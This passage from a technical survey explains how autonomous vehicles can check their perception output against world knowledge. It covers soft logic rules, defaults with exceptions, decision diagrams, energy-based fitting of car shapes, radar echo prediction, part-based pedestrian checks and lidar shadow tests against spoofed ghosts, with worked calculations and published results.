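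A soft rule would have allowed strong sensor evidence to outweigh the assumption that pedestrians are rare between junctions. Suppose the rule sets the odds that an unidentified object on the road there is a pedestrian at 1 to 50, and the sensor readings are 200 times as likely if the object is a pedestrian as if it is something else. Multiplying the two gives odds of 200 to 50, or an 80 percent probability that the object is a pedestrian. A hard rule sets the starting odds to zero, so the result is zero however strong the evidence is.

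It is harder to say how much the crosswalk assumption contributed to the crash. Uber later replayed the scene in simulation with software from September 2018. This version classified the woman as a pedestrian at a distance of 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. But Uber had made several changes since the crash, including the one that preserves an object's track when its class changes, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of the crosswalk assumption. The NTSB did conclude that Uber had not adequately managed a limitation whose risk it should have anticipated.

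### Rules about classes, parts and relations

Speeds and heights are numbers, and a rule about them is an inequality. Rules about what things are and how they belong together need a different notation. Logicians use predicates, which are statements with open places: on(x, y), for example, means that object x stands on surface y. An arrow then connects a condition, called the body of the rule, to a conclusion, called its head:

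- car(x) → vehicle(x)
- arm(x) → there is a y with person(y) and part_of(x, y)
- traffic_light(x) and on(x, y) → not carriageway(y)

The rule about cars follows from the meaning of the words and has no exceptions. It is useful when separate parts of the software report a general and a specific class for the same object.

The rule about arms is true of living bodies, but mannequins and advertising posters have arms too. The object list can also violate the rule when the rule holds in the street. If a parked van hides all of a person except an arm, the list may contain an arm and no person. This is useful for a plausibility check, because the violation can point to a pedestrian whom the software has missed. Few other rules about reported objects can reveal a false negative.

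The rule about traffic lights usually holds, but workers put temporary lights on the carriageway during roadworks. Most rules about relations also have occasional exceptions.

Manas and colleagues describe two methods that use relations between labels. In "knowledge-refined prediction sets", the software gives each road user a set of possible labels for its class, its location and its action. Each set is large enough to contain the true label with a probability the user chooses. The software then uses a knowledge graph, which stores the labels that go together, to remove those that do not fit. In tests on two collections of road video, this made the sets up to 80 percent smaller and raised the consistency between them by up to 30 percent, while keeping the chosen probability. The other method uses the objects already reported in a scene to predict which kind of object is missing. On real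 driving data, it ranked the right kind first in 87 percent of cases. Such a prediction justifies little more than a second look, because many ordinary scenes lack something that usually belongs in them.

### Probabilistic soft logic, step by step

Probabilistic soft logic is a framework for rules that hold to a degree. *Plants Don't Walk on the Street* (Adilova, Schulz and colleagues, 2021), from the Fraunhofer institute IAIS and Volkswagen, uses it to correct a neural network that assigns a class to every pixel of a camera image. The paper covers pedestrians, traffic signs and traffic signals. Strict logic was unsuitable because an object on a zebra crossing near a traffic sign is probably a person, but could be a dog or part of a construction site.

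One of their rules, with its variables renamed, is:

0.246: on_pavement(A) and close(A, B) and signal(B) → pedestrian(A)

If object A stands on a pavement close to object B, and B is a traffic signal, then A is probably a pedestrian. The number in front of the rule is its weight. The following calculation uses this weight with invented values for the objects.

Every statement gets a truth value between 0 and 1 instead of "true" or "false". For example, on_pavement(A) might be 0.9, close(A, B) 0.8 and signal(B) 0.9, while the network gives A a value of only 0.2 for being a pedestrian.

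**Combining the conditions.** The framework calculates "and" with a formula named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz. For three statements, one adds the values and subtracts 2, and replaces any negative result with 0:

max(0, 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9 − 2) = 0.6

As in ordinary logic, the result is 1 if all three values are 1, and 0 if any of them is 0.

**Measuring the violation.** The rule is fully satisfied if the value of its head is at least that of its body. Here the body has a value of 0.6 and the head 0.2, so the head falls short by 0.4. The penalty is the weight times the square of this shortfall, 0.246 × 0.4² ≈ 0.04.

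**Finding the best values.** The software now looks for the value p of pedestrian(A) that makes the sum of all penalties as small as possible. Another rule in the set, with a weight of 0.957, makes anything on a pavement a probable pedestrian. Its body has the value 0.9. Suppose that the network's own result pulls p back towards 0.2 with a weight of 1. For values of p up to 0.6, the sum is

0.246 · (0.6 − p)² + 0.957 · (0.9 − p)² + 1 · (p − 0.2)²

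It is smallest at p ≈ 0.55. The two rules have changed the object from an unlikely pedestrian to a fairly likely one, without simply overriding the network's output.

The name includes "probabilistic" because the method converts the total penalty into a probability, and a smaller penalty makes the combination of values more probable. A rule without a weight is a hard rule, which the solution must satisfy exactly. Adilova and colleagues use one such rule, which requires an object's values for the three classes to add up to 1. In the example, "traffic sign" and "traffic signal" must therefore share the remaining 0.45.

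Adilova and colleagues learned the weights from labelled images instead of choosing them by hand. The rule that an object near a traffic sign is a pedestrian received a weight close to zero, so they discarded it. Learning the weights is thus an easy way to find common-sense rules that don't help. But a learned weight measures how well a rule fitted the recordings, so it describes what was normal in them. The more a check relies on such weights, the closer it comes to anomaly detection. They also suggest fixing some weights deliberately, or adding specific rules, because dangerous situations are rare in the data. For example, a sign that warns of children could make the system more likely to classify an object as a child.

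They tested the method on A2D2, a public collection of driving images from Audi. They chose a small network, partly because its limited performance would make any benefit easy to see. They then added artificial brightness, fog, frost or snow to the images at five levels of severity. The network's scores dropped sharply, while the rules' scores hardly changed. Combining the two gave better results than the network alone.

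Part of this stability came from the set-up. The outlines of the objects came from the correct labels, which fog cannot affect, whereas a vehicle would have to find the objects in the fog first. The test also included only about 20 pedestrians, compared with about 2,000 traffic signs. Confidence in some of the rules rose for the wrong reason, because brightness and snow add white to an image, and white is one of the colours the rules use to recognise signs. The experiment shows that the rules can add information that a network lacks when it is performing poorly, but it does not show how well they work when the objects are uncertain.

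### Logic programs with defaults and exceptions

A weight lumps all the exceptions to a rule together, whereas a logic program can name each one. *AUTO-DISCERN* (2021), a proposal for making driving decisions with such programs, gives the example that a car moving fast on a road normally has a driver inside. This is a default, meaning that the program draws the conclusion unless it has information that an exception applies. If it receives information that the car is a driverless taxi, it withdraws the conclusion. In ordinary mathematical logic, by contrast, a new fact never invalidates something already proved.

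A default about traffic lights might look like this:

stops(V) if faces_red_light(V) and not exception(V)

Here, "not" means that the program cannot show that an exception applies. An ambulance on call would be an exception, as would a driver already seen running a light. Adding another exception takes one more line and does not change the rule.

*AUTO-DISCERN* uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which software looks for sets of conclusions that are consistent with all the rules. Each set, called an answer set, describes one possible state of the world. Suppose several cars ahead have stopped, and the rules list two possible causes, a red light and an obstacle. One answer set then contains a red light and another contains an obstacle. If the map shows no junction nearby, and a rule excludes traffic lights away from junctions, only the answer set with the obstacle remains.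 *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (2020) applies the technique to tracking. Its program matches new detections to existing tracks and at the same time infers events that would explain the match.

In *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a checker with defaults and exceptions and tested it in the driving simulator CARLA. The checker is a logic program in the style of Prolog, an older language that starts from a question and works backwards through the rules. They suggest extending it with answer set programming, which would let it consider several possible worlds when information is missing.

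The checker uses the behaviour of other drivers as evidence. From six camera images, one neural network produces a view from above of the surrounding 100 by 100 metres. Another determines what each nearby vehicle is doing, such as turning left or changing lane. If at least two vehicles do the same thing at nearly the same place within 20 seconds, the system treats them as a group. The logic program then applies rules such as these:

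- The light is red if there is a junction and the vehicle in front has stopped at it.
- The light is red if a group of vehicles is crossing the junction and the automated car is not part of the group.
- There is an undetected obstacle if a group changes lane at the same place, unless a nearby junction explains the change.

When the rules contradict the network, the rules win. In recordings from four simulated towns, with 100 or 200 other vehicles in each and rain in some, the share of frames with the right answer about a red light changed as follows:

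| | 100 vehicles: network alone | 100 vehicles: with rules | 200 vehicles: network alone | 200 vehicles: with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | 48% | 85% | 76% | 84% |
| Town 2 | 24% | 67% | 51% | 84% |
| Town 3 | 41% | 55% | 26% | 81% |
| Town 4 | 35% | 41% | 63% | 69% |

The rules helped in all eight recordings, but the network was weak. In five of the recordings, it answered a question with two possible answers wrong more often than right. *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2025), an earlier account of the work, notes that the size of the gain also depends on how often the rules apply. When they did apply, they were right about 70 to 95 percent of the time, so they should not overrule a detector that is right 99 percent of the time.

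Kimbrell and colleagues address this problem in a second version, which applies the rules only when the network's estimated uncertainty exceeds a threshold. They added noise to the traffic light detector and tested it in four towns. The network alone was right in 61 to 79 percent of frames, and the network with the rules was right in 83 to 96 percent, although the rules ran on far fewer frames than in the first version.

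With the rules always on, the system detected a stopped vehicle blocking the road in 100 percent of frames, compared with 23 to 93 percent for the network alone. But every frame in this test contained an obstruction, and every recording contained a group of cars changing lane to avoid it. A program that always reported an obstacle would also have scored 100 percent. The second version had a harder test, with animals that the network had never encountered in training and that appeared in only a few frames. The network alone detected none of them. With the rules, it detected 29 percent in one town and 33 percent in another, with no false alarms.

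This kind of reasoning is riskier when it removes a hazard than when it adds one. Kimbrell and colleagues describe a driver who sees several cars pass an apparent stop sign without stopping and concludes that it is probably not a stop sign. If those cars were ignoring a real sign, the conclusion would be wrong and dangerous. Wrongly inferring an obstacle from other drivers' behaviour leads at most to unnecessary braking, which has its own risks but is usually the smaller mistake. A rule based on custom can therefore justify adding a suspected hazard but not deleting one.

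### Evaluating the rules in advance

A check that runs on every frame has only a fraction of a second to apply all its rules to all the objects in the scene. Hardi Hungar of the German Aerospace Center has proposed evaluating the rules in advance and storing the results in an algebraic decision diagram, so that the vehicle only has to look them up. *Applying Decision Graphs in the Context of Automated Driving* (Hungar, 2019) considers probabilistic rules that check whether the classes a neural network assigns to the regions of an image are consistent. *Fast plausibility checks of image interpretation maps* (Hungar, 2021) applies the idea to rules that assign probabilities to geometrical relations between regions.

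A decision diagram is a chain of yes-or-no questions that branches and ends in a number. Take a region that the network has labelled "car", and three questions about it: whether sky surrounds it, whether there is road directly beneath it, and whether there is a lorry directly beneath it. A complete table of the answers would have eight rows. With invented scores, the diagram is shorter:

1. Does sky surround the region? If yes, the score is 0.01. If no, go to question 2.
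2. Is there road directly beneath it? If yes, the score is 0.95. If no, go to question 3.
3. Is there a lorry directly beneath it? If yes, the score is 0.6. If no, it is 0.1.

If sky surrounds the region, the other answers make no difference, so the diagram leaves those questions out. It also merges branches that lead to the same results. The saving grows with the number of relations. Twenty yes-or-no relations have more than a million combinations, but a vehicle needs at most twenty answers to find the score for any of them.

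The method has two drawbacks. A diagram can become very large if few combinations lead to the same result or if the questions come in an unfavourable order. The method also accepts only yes-or-no answers, so someone has to choose the distance below which an object counts as "close". Probabilistic soft logic avoids that choice by letting the statement "the object is close" be true to a degree, such as 0.8, but it has to solve an optimisation problem for each scene.

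Precomputed rules can still contradict one another. One rule may require that every vehicle in a lane move along it, while another accepts vehicles that have broken down there. *Verification of Logical Consistency in Robotic Reasoning* (2016) uses binary decision diagrams, whose results are only true or false, to search for contradictions in a robot's rules. Engineers can run this search before they install the rules, and the counterexamples it produces can help them correct the contradictions.

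### What to record for each rule

A later reader learns very little from a line such as "0.768: on_road(A) → pedestrian(A)". The rule comes from Adilova and colleagues, again with renamed predicates. It makes sense in their experiment because the only alternatives are traffic signs and signals, which seldom stand on the road. On an ordinary street it would favour classifying every car as a pedestrian, so anyone who copied the rule without its scope would introduce an error. A usable entry needs five pieces of information besides the rule.

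The *source* is where the knowledge comes from: a law of physics, a measurement, a map from a certain date, a statute, or a set of training images. It determines how firmly the rule holds and what would justify revising it. A braking limit needs revision if tyres improve, and a learned weight whenever the training data change.

The *scope* is the set of classes, places and conditions for which the rule holds. Adilova and colleagues based some of their colour rules on German traffic signs, so engineers would have to review those rules before using them in another country.

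The *tolerance* may have to grow with distance, because most sensors locate distant objects less precisely than near ones. A soft rule also needs a weight.

The *exceptions* should include those that last only briefly. Cars take a moment to start moving after a light turns green, so a stationary queue during that time is not evidence of a red light. Kimbrell and colleagues therefore excluded the first few frames after such a change from their evaluation of the rules.

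The *consequence* is what a violation should change. It can cast doubt on an object's class, its speed or its existence, and the entry should name the part in question. For three of the rules discussed here, with illustrative tolerances, the entries might read:

| | A car rests on the road or on a carrier | A car brakes at no more than 1 g | Pedestrians are rarer away from crosswalks |
|---|---|---|---|
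| Source | Gravity | Tyre friction, braking tests | Local counts |
| Scope | Cars within 50 metres, where the road height is known | Ordinary cars on public roads | City streets with marked crosswalks |
| Tolerance | 0.3 metres | 0.3 g, averaged over half a second | 2 metres from the crosswalk, low weight |
| Exceptions | A car thrown into the air in a crash | Collisions | Too many to list, so the rule is soft |
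| Consequence | Doubt the height, and look for a missed carrier | Doubt the speed, and keep the object | Lower the trust in the class slightly, and never delete the object |

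## Checking a single detected object

A rule such as "a car rests on the road" can serve as a check if software can test it using the reported box. A check can compare a detection's class, position, size and orientation with one another, with the road and with the raw sensor data. Comparing three lengths takes almost no time, while fitting a three-dimensional model of a car can take most of a second, so it makes sense to run the fast checks first and the slow ones only on boxes that pass.

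*Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization* (Vivekanandan, Maier and Zöllner, 2022) presents a checker of this kind for cars. It runs beside the detector and uses camera images and lidar points. Each of its main tests produces an "energy", a number that is zero if the box agrees perfectly with the knowledge and increases with the disagreement.

### Size, ground contact and orientation

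The checker first compares the size of the box with that of an average car and rejects the box if the size is implausible. This catches a car ten metres tall but probably few other errors. A detector trained on real cars has learned how large they are, so even its false detections tend to be the size of a car.

For ground contact, the checker needs to know where the road is. It fits a plane to the lidar points with RANSAC, a method that tries many planes through a few random points each and keeps the one that agrees with the most other points. If the plane has the equation ax + by + cz = d, the height of the road at position (x, y) is

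g(x, y) = (d − ax − by) / c

The bottom of a box with height h lies h/2 below its centre, whose height is t_z. The energy for height over ground is the squared gap between the bottom of the box and the road:

E_HoG = (t_z − h/2 − g(x, y))²

A box 1.5 metres tall whose centre is 1.75 metres above the road floats by one metre, so its energy is 1.

The energy for orientation compares the upward direction u of the box with the direction n perpendicular to the road, where both have length one:

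E_Rot = (1 − u · n)²

The product u · n is the cosine of the angle between u and n. An upright car has a product of 1 and therefore an energy of 0, while a car lying on its side has a product of 0 and an energy of 1.

Vivekanandan and colleagues treat a box as a false positive if its energy exceeds 0.5. This limit corresponds to a height gap of 0.71 metres (the square root of 0.5) or a tilt of 73 degrees. A box tilted by 45 degrees has an energy of only 0.09 and passes. The threshold is therefore fairly strict for height but rejects almost nothing for orientation except a car that has rolled onto its side. Such a car may be real, so it belongs among the exceptions to the rule.

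### What a one-degree error in the road does

The ground-contact test is only as good as the estimate of the road. If the estimated slope is wrong by one degree, the expected height of the road at distance r is wrong by r · tan 1°:

| Distance | Error in expected height | Squared | Correct box at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.17 m | 0.03 | passes |
| 30 m | 0.52 m | 0.27 | passes |
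| 50 m | 0.87 m | 0.76 | fails |

A correct box at 50 metres would fail because of this term alone, as would any box beyond about 40 metres. Vivekanandan and colleagues check only objects up to 30 metres ahead or behind, so their tests avoid the problem. Even at 30 metres, a one-degree error takes up 0.52 of the permitted 0.71 metres, leaving only 0.18 metres for errors in the box itself.

The road can also differ from the plane because it isn't flat. If its slope increases by 2 percentage points 20 metres ahead, then at 50 metres the road is 0.6 metres above the plane.

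A tolerance that grows with distance solves part of the problem. One could accept a box if

|t_z − h/2 − g(x, y)| ≤ 0.3 m + r · tan 1°

This allows a gap of 0.82 metres at 30 metres and 1.17 metres at 50 metres. At 50 metres, the correct box now passes, but so does a ghost floating a metre above the road. The road height is too uncertain there to justify rejecting either.

### Enough lidar points

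A solid object normally reflects some laser pulses, so a box with hardly any lidar points in it is suspect. How many points to expect depends on class and distance. Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, counted them in KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings from Karlsruhe. These are some of the averages per object:

| | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m | 45–50 m |
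|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2,040 | 865 | 208 | 117 | 36 |
| Pedestrian | 455 | 207 | 62 | 42 | 16 |
| Cyclist | 651 | 263 | 78 | 53 | 12 |

A fixed minimum of 50 lidar points per object would reject the average pedestrian at 25 metres and the average car at 45 metres. Many real objects have fewer points than average, for instance because a parked van hides half of the object. The minimum therefore has to depend on the object's class, distance and visibility, and engineers have to set it again for a lidar with more or fewer laser beams.

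Vivekanandan and colleagues require a minimum number of points partly because the next test, a fit to the shape of a car, is meaningless with too few. They also reject a box if Mask R-CNN, a neural network that marks the pixels belonging to each object, has found no matching object in the camera image. This test relies on redundancy instead of world knowledge. If Mask R-CNN misses a real car, the checker will reject the car's correct detection.

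### Fitting the shape of a car

The two remaining energies use a flexible model of a car, which Vivekanandan and colleagues derived from ShapeNet, a library of three-dimensional computer models. The model starts as an average car, and five numbers, together called z, change its shape. For any point x, the function Φ(x, z) gives the distance to the model's surface, with a negative sign if the point is inside.

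**Fit to the lidar points.** The first of these energies averages the squared distances between the N lidar points in the box and the model's surface:

E_CD = (1/N) · Σ ρ(Φ(x_i, z)²)

The function ρ keeps a few stray points from dominating the result. It leaves a squared distance s unchanged up to a limit ε and replaces larger ones with 2√s − ε. The two parts join smoothly only if ε is 1, in which case a point 3 metres from the surface counts as 5 instead of 9. "CD" stands for Chamfer distance, which normally measures the gaps between two sets of points in both directions. This version measures only from the lidar points to the model, so a part of the model with no points near it does not increase the distance. This is sensible because a lidar records only the near side of a car, but it also means that a handful of points can fit a car by chance.

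**Fit to the camera image.** The other energy compares the outline of the model with the pixels that Mask R-CNN has assigned to the car:

E_Sil = −(1/|Ω|) · Σ ln( p_fg · π + p_bg · (1 − π) )

The sum runs over all pixels in a region Ω of the image. For each pixel, π is close to 1 if the model covers it and close to 0 if not, while p_fg and p_bg are the network's probabilities that the pixel belongs to the car or to the background. A pixel with a p_fg of 0.9 and a p_bg of 0.1 adds about 0.1 (−ln 0.9) to the sum if the model covers it and about 2.3 (−ln 0.1) if not. To save time, the checker evaluates only every 64th pixel.

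The total energy is a weighted sum:

E = α₀ · E_Sil + α₁ · E_CD + α₂ · E_HoG + α₃ · E_Rot

Vivekanandan and colleagues call the four energies uncalibrated, meaning that equal values do not represent equally serious disagreements. The comparison between 0.71 metres and 73 degrees shows how large the difference can be, and the weights have to compensate for it.

#### The two-step optimisation

The checker places the average car at the reported box, then adjusts twelve numbers (three for position, four for orientation and five for shape) to make the total energy as small as possible.

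In the first step, the weights are 0.5 for the outline, 10 for the lidar points and 5 each for height and orientation. The high weight on the lidar points makes the model move and change shape until it fits them well. For most ghosts, no position or shape fits, so the energy stays high.

A truck that the detector has reported as a car can pass the first step, because the optimiser may find a position in which the truck's points fit a car. The second step is meant to catch this. It starts from the result of the first step but uses different weights, which emphasise that the wheels must stand on the road. A model fitted to a real car already stands on the road, so little changes, but a model fitted to part of a truck has to move away from the lidar points to reach the road, which raises E_CD. The published weights for this step are 10, 0.1, 1, 50 and 10,000, but there are only four terms, so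 it is unclear which weight belongs to which term.

The checker then applies the threshold of 0.5 to the resulting energy, for which it uses the fit to the lidar points:

plausible if E ≤ 0.5, implausible if E > 0.5

Since the optimiser may have moved the model, a low energy means that something shaped like a car stands near the reported box, but the box itself may still be inaccurate.

#### How the method performed

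To choose the threshold, Vivekanandan and colleagues took boxes from nuScenes, another public collection of driving recordings, and shifted some of them at random to create false positives. Half of the boxes in the resulting set were false. A threshold of 0.5 removed most of these.

This test favours the method because some of the false boxes had been lifted off the ground, and the method checks for ground contact. Any box lifted by more than 0.71 metres automatically fails that check. Vivekanandan and colleagues do not state how many boxes they lifted or how far, so the effect on the result is unknown. Lifted boxes also differ from the detector's own mistakes. The detector may misclassify a truck as a car, but it has no particular tendency to place a real car in mid-air.

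The comparison on KITTI is more informative because the false positives came from a real detector. MonoRUn estimates three-dimensional boxes from single-camera images, which makes distance hard to judge. On the "easy" part of KITTI, filtering its output raised average precision, a combined score for false and missed detections, by what Vivekanandan and colleagues call a wide margin, though they show the result as curves and give no figures in the text. The checker also measures distances with a lidar, which MonoRUn does not use while driving, so the improvement does not come from world knowledge alone. Simply testing for lidar points in the box might have achieved part of the improvement.

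The optimisation took 680 milliseconds per box on an ordinary processor without parallel computing. At 20 m/s, a car travels 13.6 metres in that time. Checking ten boxes one after another would take almost seven seconds. About 70 percent of the time went into adjusting the shape, which a graphics processor could speed up considerably.

In the failure cases that Vivekanandan and colleagues show, the checker rejected real cars. Noise and distortion from movement had displaced the lidar points so much that no car shape fitted them. Rejecting a real car is the more dangerous kind of mistake if the vehicle deletes whatever the checker rejects.

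### Predicting the radar echoes

The checker above tests whether the measured points fit a car. The radar method of Engert and colleagues makes a closer comparison with the raw data by predicting the whole measurement.

One radar check first uses a vehicle's reported position and heading to determine which of its sides face the radar. It divides these sides into squares of 10 by 10 centimetres, to a depth of 30 centimetres, because radar waves typically penetrate about that far into a car's structure. For each square, it predicts the number of detections and the strength of the echo, which depends on the distance and the angle at which the wave strikes the surface. It also adds detections for the wheels. The top of a rolling wheel moves at twice the car's speed while the bottom stands still, so the radar measures many different speeds at one wheel.

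They then compare the prediction with the measurement by the first-order Wasserstein distance. For two distributions along a line of equal bins, it is

W₁ = Δ · Σ |P_k − Q_k|

where Δ is the width of a bin, and P_k and Q_k are the shares of the two distributions that lie in the first k bins. The result is the smallest average move that turns one distribution into the other. Suppose that the predicted shares of the echoes in four 10-centimetre bins are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4:

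| Measured shares | What has to move | W₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.3 of the echoes by one bin | 3 cm |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.3 of the echoes by three bins | 9 cm |

In a bin-by-bin comparison, both measurements would be equally wrong, since each differs from the prediction by 0.3 in two bins. The Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far the echoes are from where they should be.

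Engert and colleagues calculate this distance for three features: the positions of the echoes, their number along each side and their strength. They repeat the calculation for 21 headings, from 10 degrees left of the reported heading to 10 degrees right of it. For each feature, they rescale the distances so that the best heading gets 0 and the worst gets 1, and they choose the heading with the lowest sum. In one of their examples, the reported heading had a sum of about 1.7 out of a possible 3, and a rotation of 6 degrees gave the lowest sum.

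On the 1,192 test frames, the errors in heading changed as follows:

| | Neural network alone | With the radar check |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square error | 5.28° | 4.29° |
| Frames with an error below 2° | 34.5% | 41.8% |
| Frames with an error of 5° or more | 23.7% | 15.9% |
| Error exceeded in 5% of frames | 11.16° | 9.37° |

The improvement is clear, but all the data came from one test vehicle in an indoor facility, with a stationary radar that reached 25 metres. When Engert and colleagues applied the method to boxes with the correct heading, it still rotated them by 3.35 degrees on average. The method can therefore detect a badly wrong heading but not confirm that a heading is accurate to within a degree or two.

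The method also does not test whether a vehicle exists. Because of the rescaling, some heading always gets the best score, even if none fits the echoes well. The calculation also converts the echoes to shares, which discards their total number, so a box with far too few echoes can still match the predicted pattern. A version for finding ghosts would need the original distances, the total count and a threshold for each.

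### Recognising a person by their parts

A pedestrian has no rigid shape to fit and often returns few lidar points. In *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) instead use the knowledge that a person has a head, arms, a torso, legs and hands.

One checker cuts the detector's reported box out of the camera image and passes it to a concept bottleneck model, a neural network with two stages. The first stage estimates whether each of several named parts, or concepts, is present. For a car, the parts are wheels, windows, headlights, doors and a licence plate. The second stage uses only these estimates, not the image, to classify the object as a person or a car. If this classification differs from the detector's, the checker raises an alarm. An engineer can then look up which parts the first stage found, which would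 be impossible with an ordinary network.

Before the first stage, a filter reduces the image to edges that depend little on colour and lighting. In artificial fog, the filter raised the share of people the model recognised from 35 to 85 percent. On clear images, the share fell slightly, from 89 to 87 percent.

Keser and colleagues first tested the checker on hallucinated objects, which are boxes that do not overlap with any labelled object of the same class. They ran the YOLOv5 detector on everyday photographs from the MS COCO dataset. The checker flagged only 4 percent of about 3,000 hallucinated people and 12 percent of hallucinated cars. When the researchers inspected more than 50 of the unflagged boxes, most contained a real person who had not been labelled, so the checker was right not to flag them. The checker therefore probably catches more than 4 percent of truly hallucinated people,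 but nobody knows how much more.

The second test covered all false positives of another detector, SqueezeDet, on KITTI, including boxes that overlap too little with the real object. Keser and colleagues ran it before and after retraining the checker on examples of this detector's errors. Precision is the share of alarms that were justified, and recall is the share of errors that led to an alarm:

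| | Precision before | Recall before | Precision after | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 96% | 7% | 81% | 56% |
| Pedestrians | 83% | 1% | 72% | 95% |

Without retraining, the checker's alarms were usually correct, but it missed almost all of the errors. Retraining made it useful, but also specific to the mistakes that one detector made on one set of roads.

The figures for pedestrians do not justify deleting the boxes that the checker flags. Of every 100 alarms, 28 were for correct detections, and some of the other 72 were for real people in badly placed boxes.

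Partly hidden people are a basic problem for this method. If a box shows only the upper half of a person, the box may be in the wrong place, or it may be right because a parked car hides the legs. The cut-out image looks much the same in both cases. Keser and colleagues suggest including a margin around the box, so that the image also shows what is hiding the rest of the person. In an outline of related doctoral work, Keser adds that concept bottleneck models depend on recognisable parts and can lose important detail by reducing an image to a few of them. For example, a pedestrian who is only a few pixels tall has no recognisable hands.

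### Empty space and lidar shadows

The lidar points around a detected object's bounding box can also help show whether the object is real. A laser pulse that returns from a wall 30 metres away has crossed 30 metres of empty air, so a car reported at 15 metres in the same direction cannot be solid. Researchers developed checks based on this principle mainly to protect vehicles against attackers who send false laser signals to the lidar, but the principle also applies to false detections that arise by accident.

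*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) introduced CARLO, which calculates two ratios for each reported vehicle:

f = cells in the box that a laser beam has crossed / all cells in the box

g = lidar points behind the box / all lidar points in the directions that the box covers

To compute f, CARLO divides the box into cubic cells with sides of 25 centimetres. A box 4 metres long, 2 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall has 768 cells. A real car stops most beams at its surface, so only the few cells in front of that surface count as crossed. If the object is a ghost, beams cross most of the box and many points lie behind it, which makes both ratios high.

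The ratio f completely separated real cars from artificial ghosts in the data used to set the thresholds, but calculating it took about 100 milliseconds per vehicle. Calculating g took only about 5 milliseconds, but g was less reliable because points on the ground made ghosts harder to tell from real cars. CARLO therefore uses g to decide the clear cases and calculates f only for the rest, which takes 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle on average. In tests with ghosts 5 to 8 metres ahead, CARLO reduced the share of ghosts that the detectors accepted from more than 95 percent to about 5.5 percent on average. At least 99.5 percent of the detections it rejected were ghosts, and the others were real vehicles at least 40 metres away.

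Besides artificial ghosts, CARLO removed some mistakes that the detectors made without any interference, such as reporting a flower bed as a vehicle. On moderately difficult cars, one detector's average precision rose slightly, from 76.9 to 78.6 percent.

#### Shadow-Catcher

CARLO works less well for pedestrians and cyclists, whose boxes are small and contain fewer points. Hau and colleagues designed Shadow-Catcher to cover them as well. It examines the region behind an object that the laser cannot reach, known as the object's lidar shadow. If the lidar is mounted at height H, and the far side of an object of height h is at distance d, the length of the shadow on the ground follows from similar triangles:

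l = d · h / (H − h)

If the lidar is 1.8 metres above the ground, a child 1.2 metres tall at a distance of 8 metres casts a shadow 16 metres long. The formula gives no finite length for an object that reaches the height of the lidar, so Shadow-Catcher sets a maximum length.

Hau and colleagues first checked by hand whether real objects have such shadows. In 120 KITTI scenes, they found shadows for 597 of 607 objects. Pedestrians had the lowest rate of the common classes, at 41 of 45. When a person stands directly in front of a car, for example, the car occupies the space where the person's shadow should be.

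A real shadow should contain no lidar points, but inaccurate boxes and stray reflections put some there. Shadow-Catcher therefore looks only at the lowest 20 centimetres above the ground, which excludes branches and signs, and gives each point a weight for its position. The weight along the shadow is

w = 0.5^(s/α)

where s is the point's distance from the start of the shadow, as a share of the shadow's length, and α controls how fast the weight falls. A similar weight falls from the centre line towards the edges, and the two multiply. The score is the average of these products, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a shadow with a score of 0.2 or more counts as anomalous.

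Since the score is an average, a single stray point close behind a real object can push it near 1. A second stage therefore checks whether the points in the shadow form dense clusters, as they do where the laser has reached the ground behind a ghost. No clusters appeared in 86 percent of real objects' shadows, compared with 4 percent of ghosts' shadows.

In 600 scenes with one artificial ghost each, the first stage detected 94 percent of the ghosts and wrongly flagged 6.9 percent of the real objects. The 120 scenes that Hau and colleagues examined by hand contained about five objects each. At that density, the first stage would raise roughly one false alarm every three frames, or more than three per second at ten frames per second. The second stage can correct some of these, but the first stage's result alone does not justify deleting an object.

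The check also has a short range. An empty region is informative only where the lidar would otherwise have measured the ground. Hau and colleagues counted an average of 859 points on a 2-by-2-metre patch of open ground 5 to 10 metres away, but only 10 at 45 to 50 metres. For their sensor, they put the effective range against deliberate deception at 10 metres. Even within that range, the check missed ghosts where the lidar had not measured the ground anyway.

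#### Later tests and uses

CARLO and Shadow-Catcher both did worse in independent tests. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reproduced both checks and found that CARLO helped only against ghosts close in front of the vehicle. CARLO also rejected more real objects when they were farther away or had false points behind them. Shadow-Catcher had difficulty even with simple ghosts because its shadow estimates were noisy. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) points out that shadows overlap in crowded scenes, which makes it hard to tell which object casts which shadow. This makes the check less reliable in crowded city traffic, where the vehicle meets the most pedestrians.

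Shadows can also reveal objects that the detector has missed. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) describes a method that starts from empty regions in the raw lidar data, rather than from detections, and looks for whatever is blocking the laser. If a shadow has no reported object in front of it, something is probably missing from the object list. The method still misses objects that cast no visible shadow.

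### Ghosts that cast a shadow

Glass and mirrors produce ghosts that occlusion checks may accept. A laser pulse reflects off a shop window, hits a real car, and returns the same way. The lidar calculates the car's position as if this path were straight, so it places the car behind the glass. Because the real car blocks the laser, its mirror image also appears solid and has a shadow.

Some methods look for such mirror images in the geometry of the points. According to *Ghost-FWL* (Ikeda, Hara and colleagues, 2026), these methods need dense scans from a stationary instrument and fail with the sparse data of a moving lidar. *Ghost-FWL* instead uses the full waveform, which records the strength of the returning light for each direction at up to 700 moments, about a nanosecond apart. A pulse that meets glass on its way often leaves several peaks in this record, whereas an ordinary lidar reports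 only a distance.

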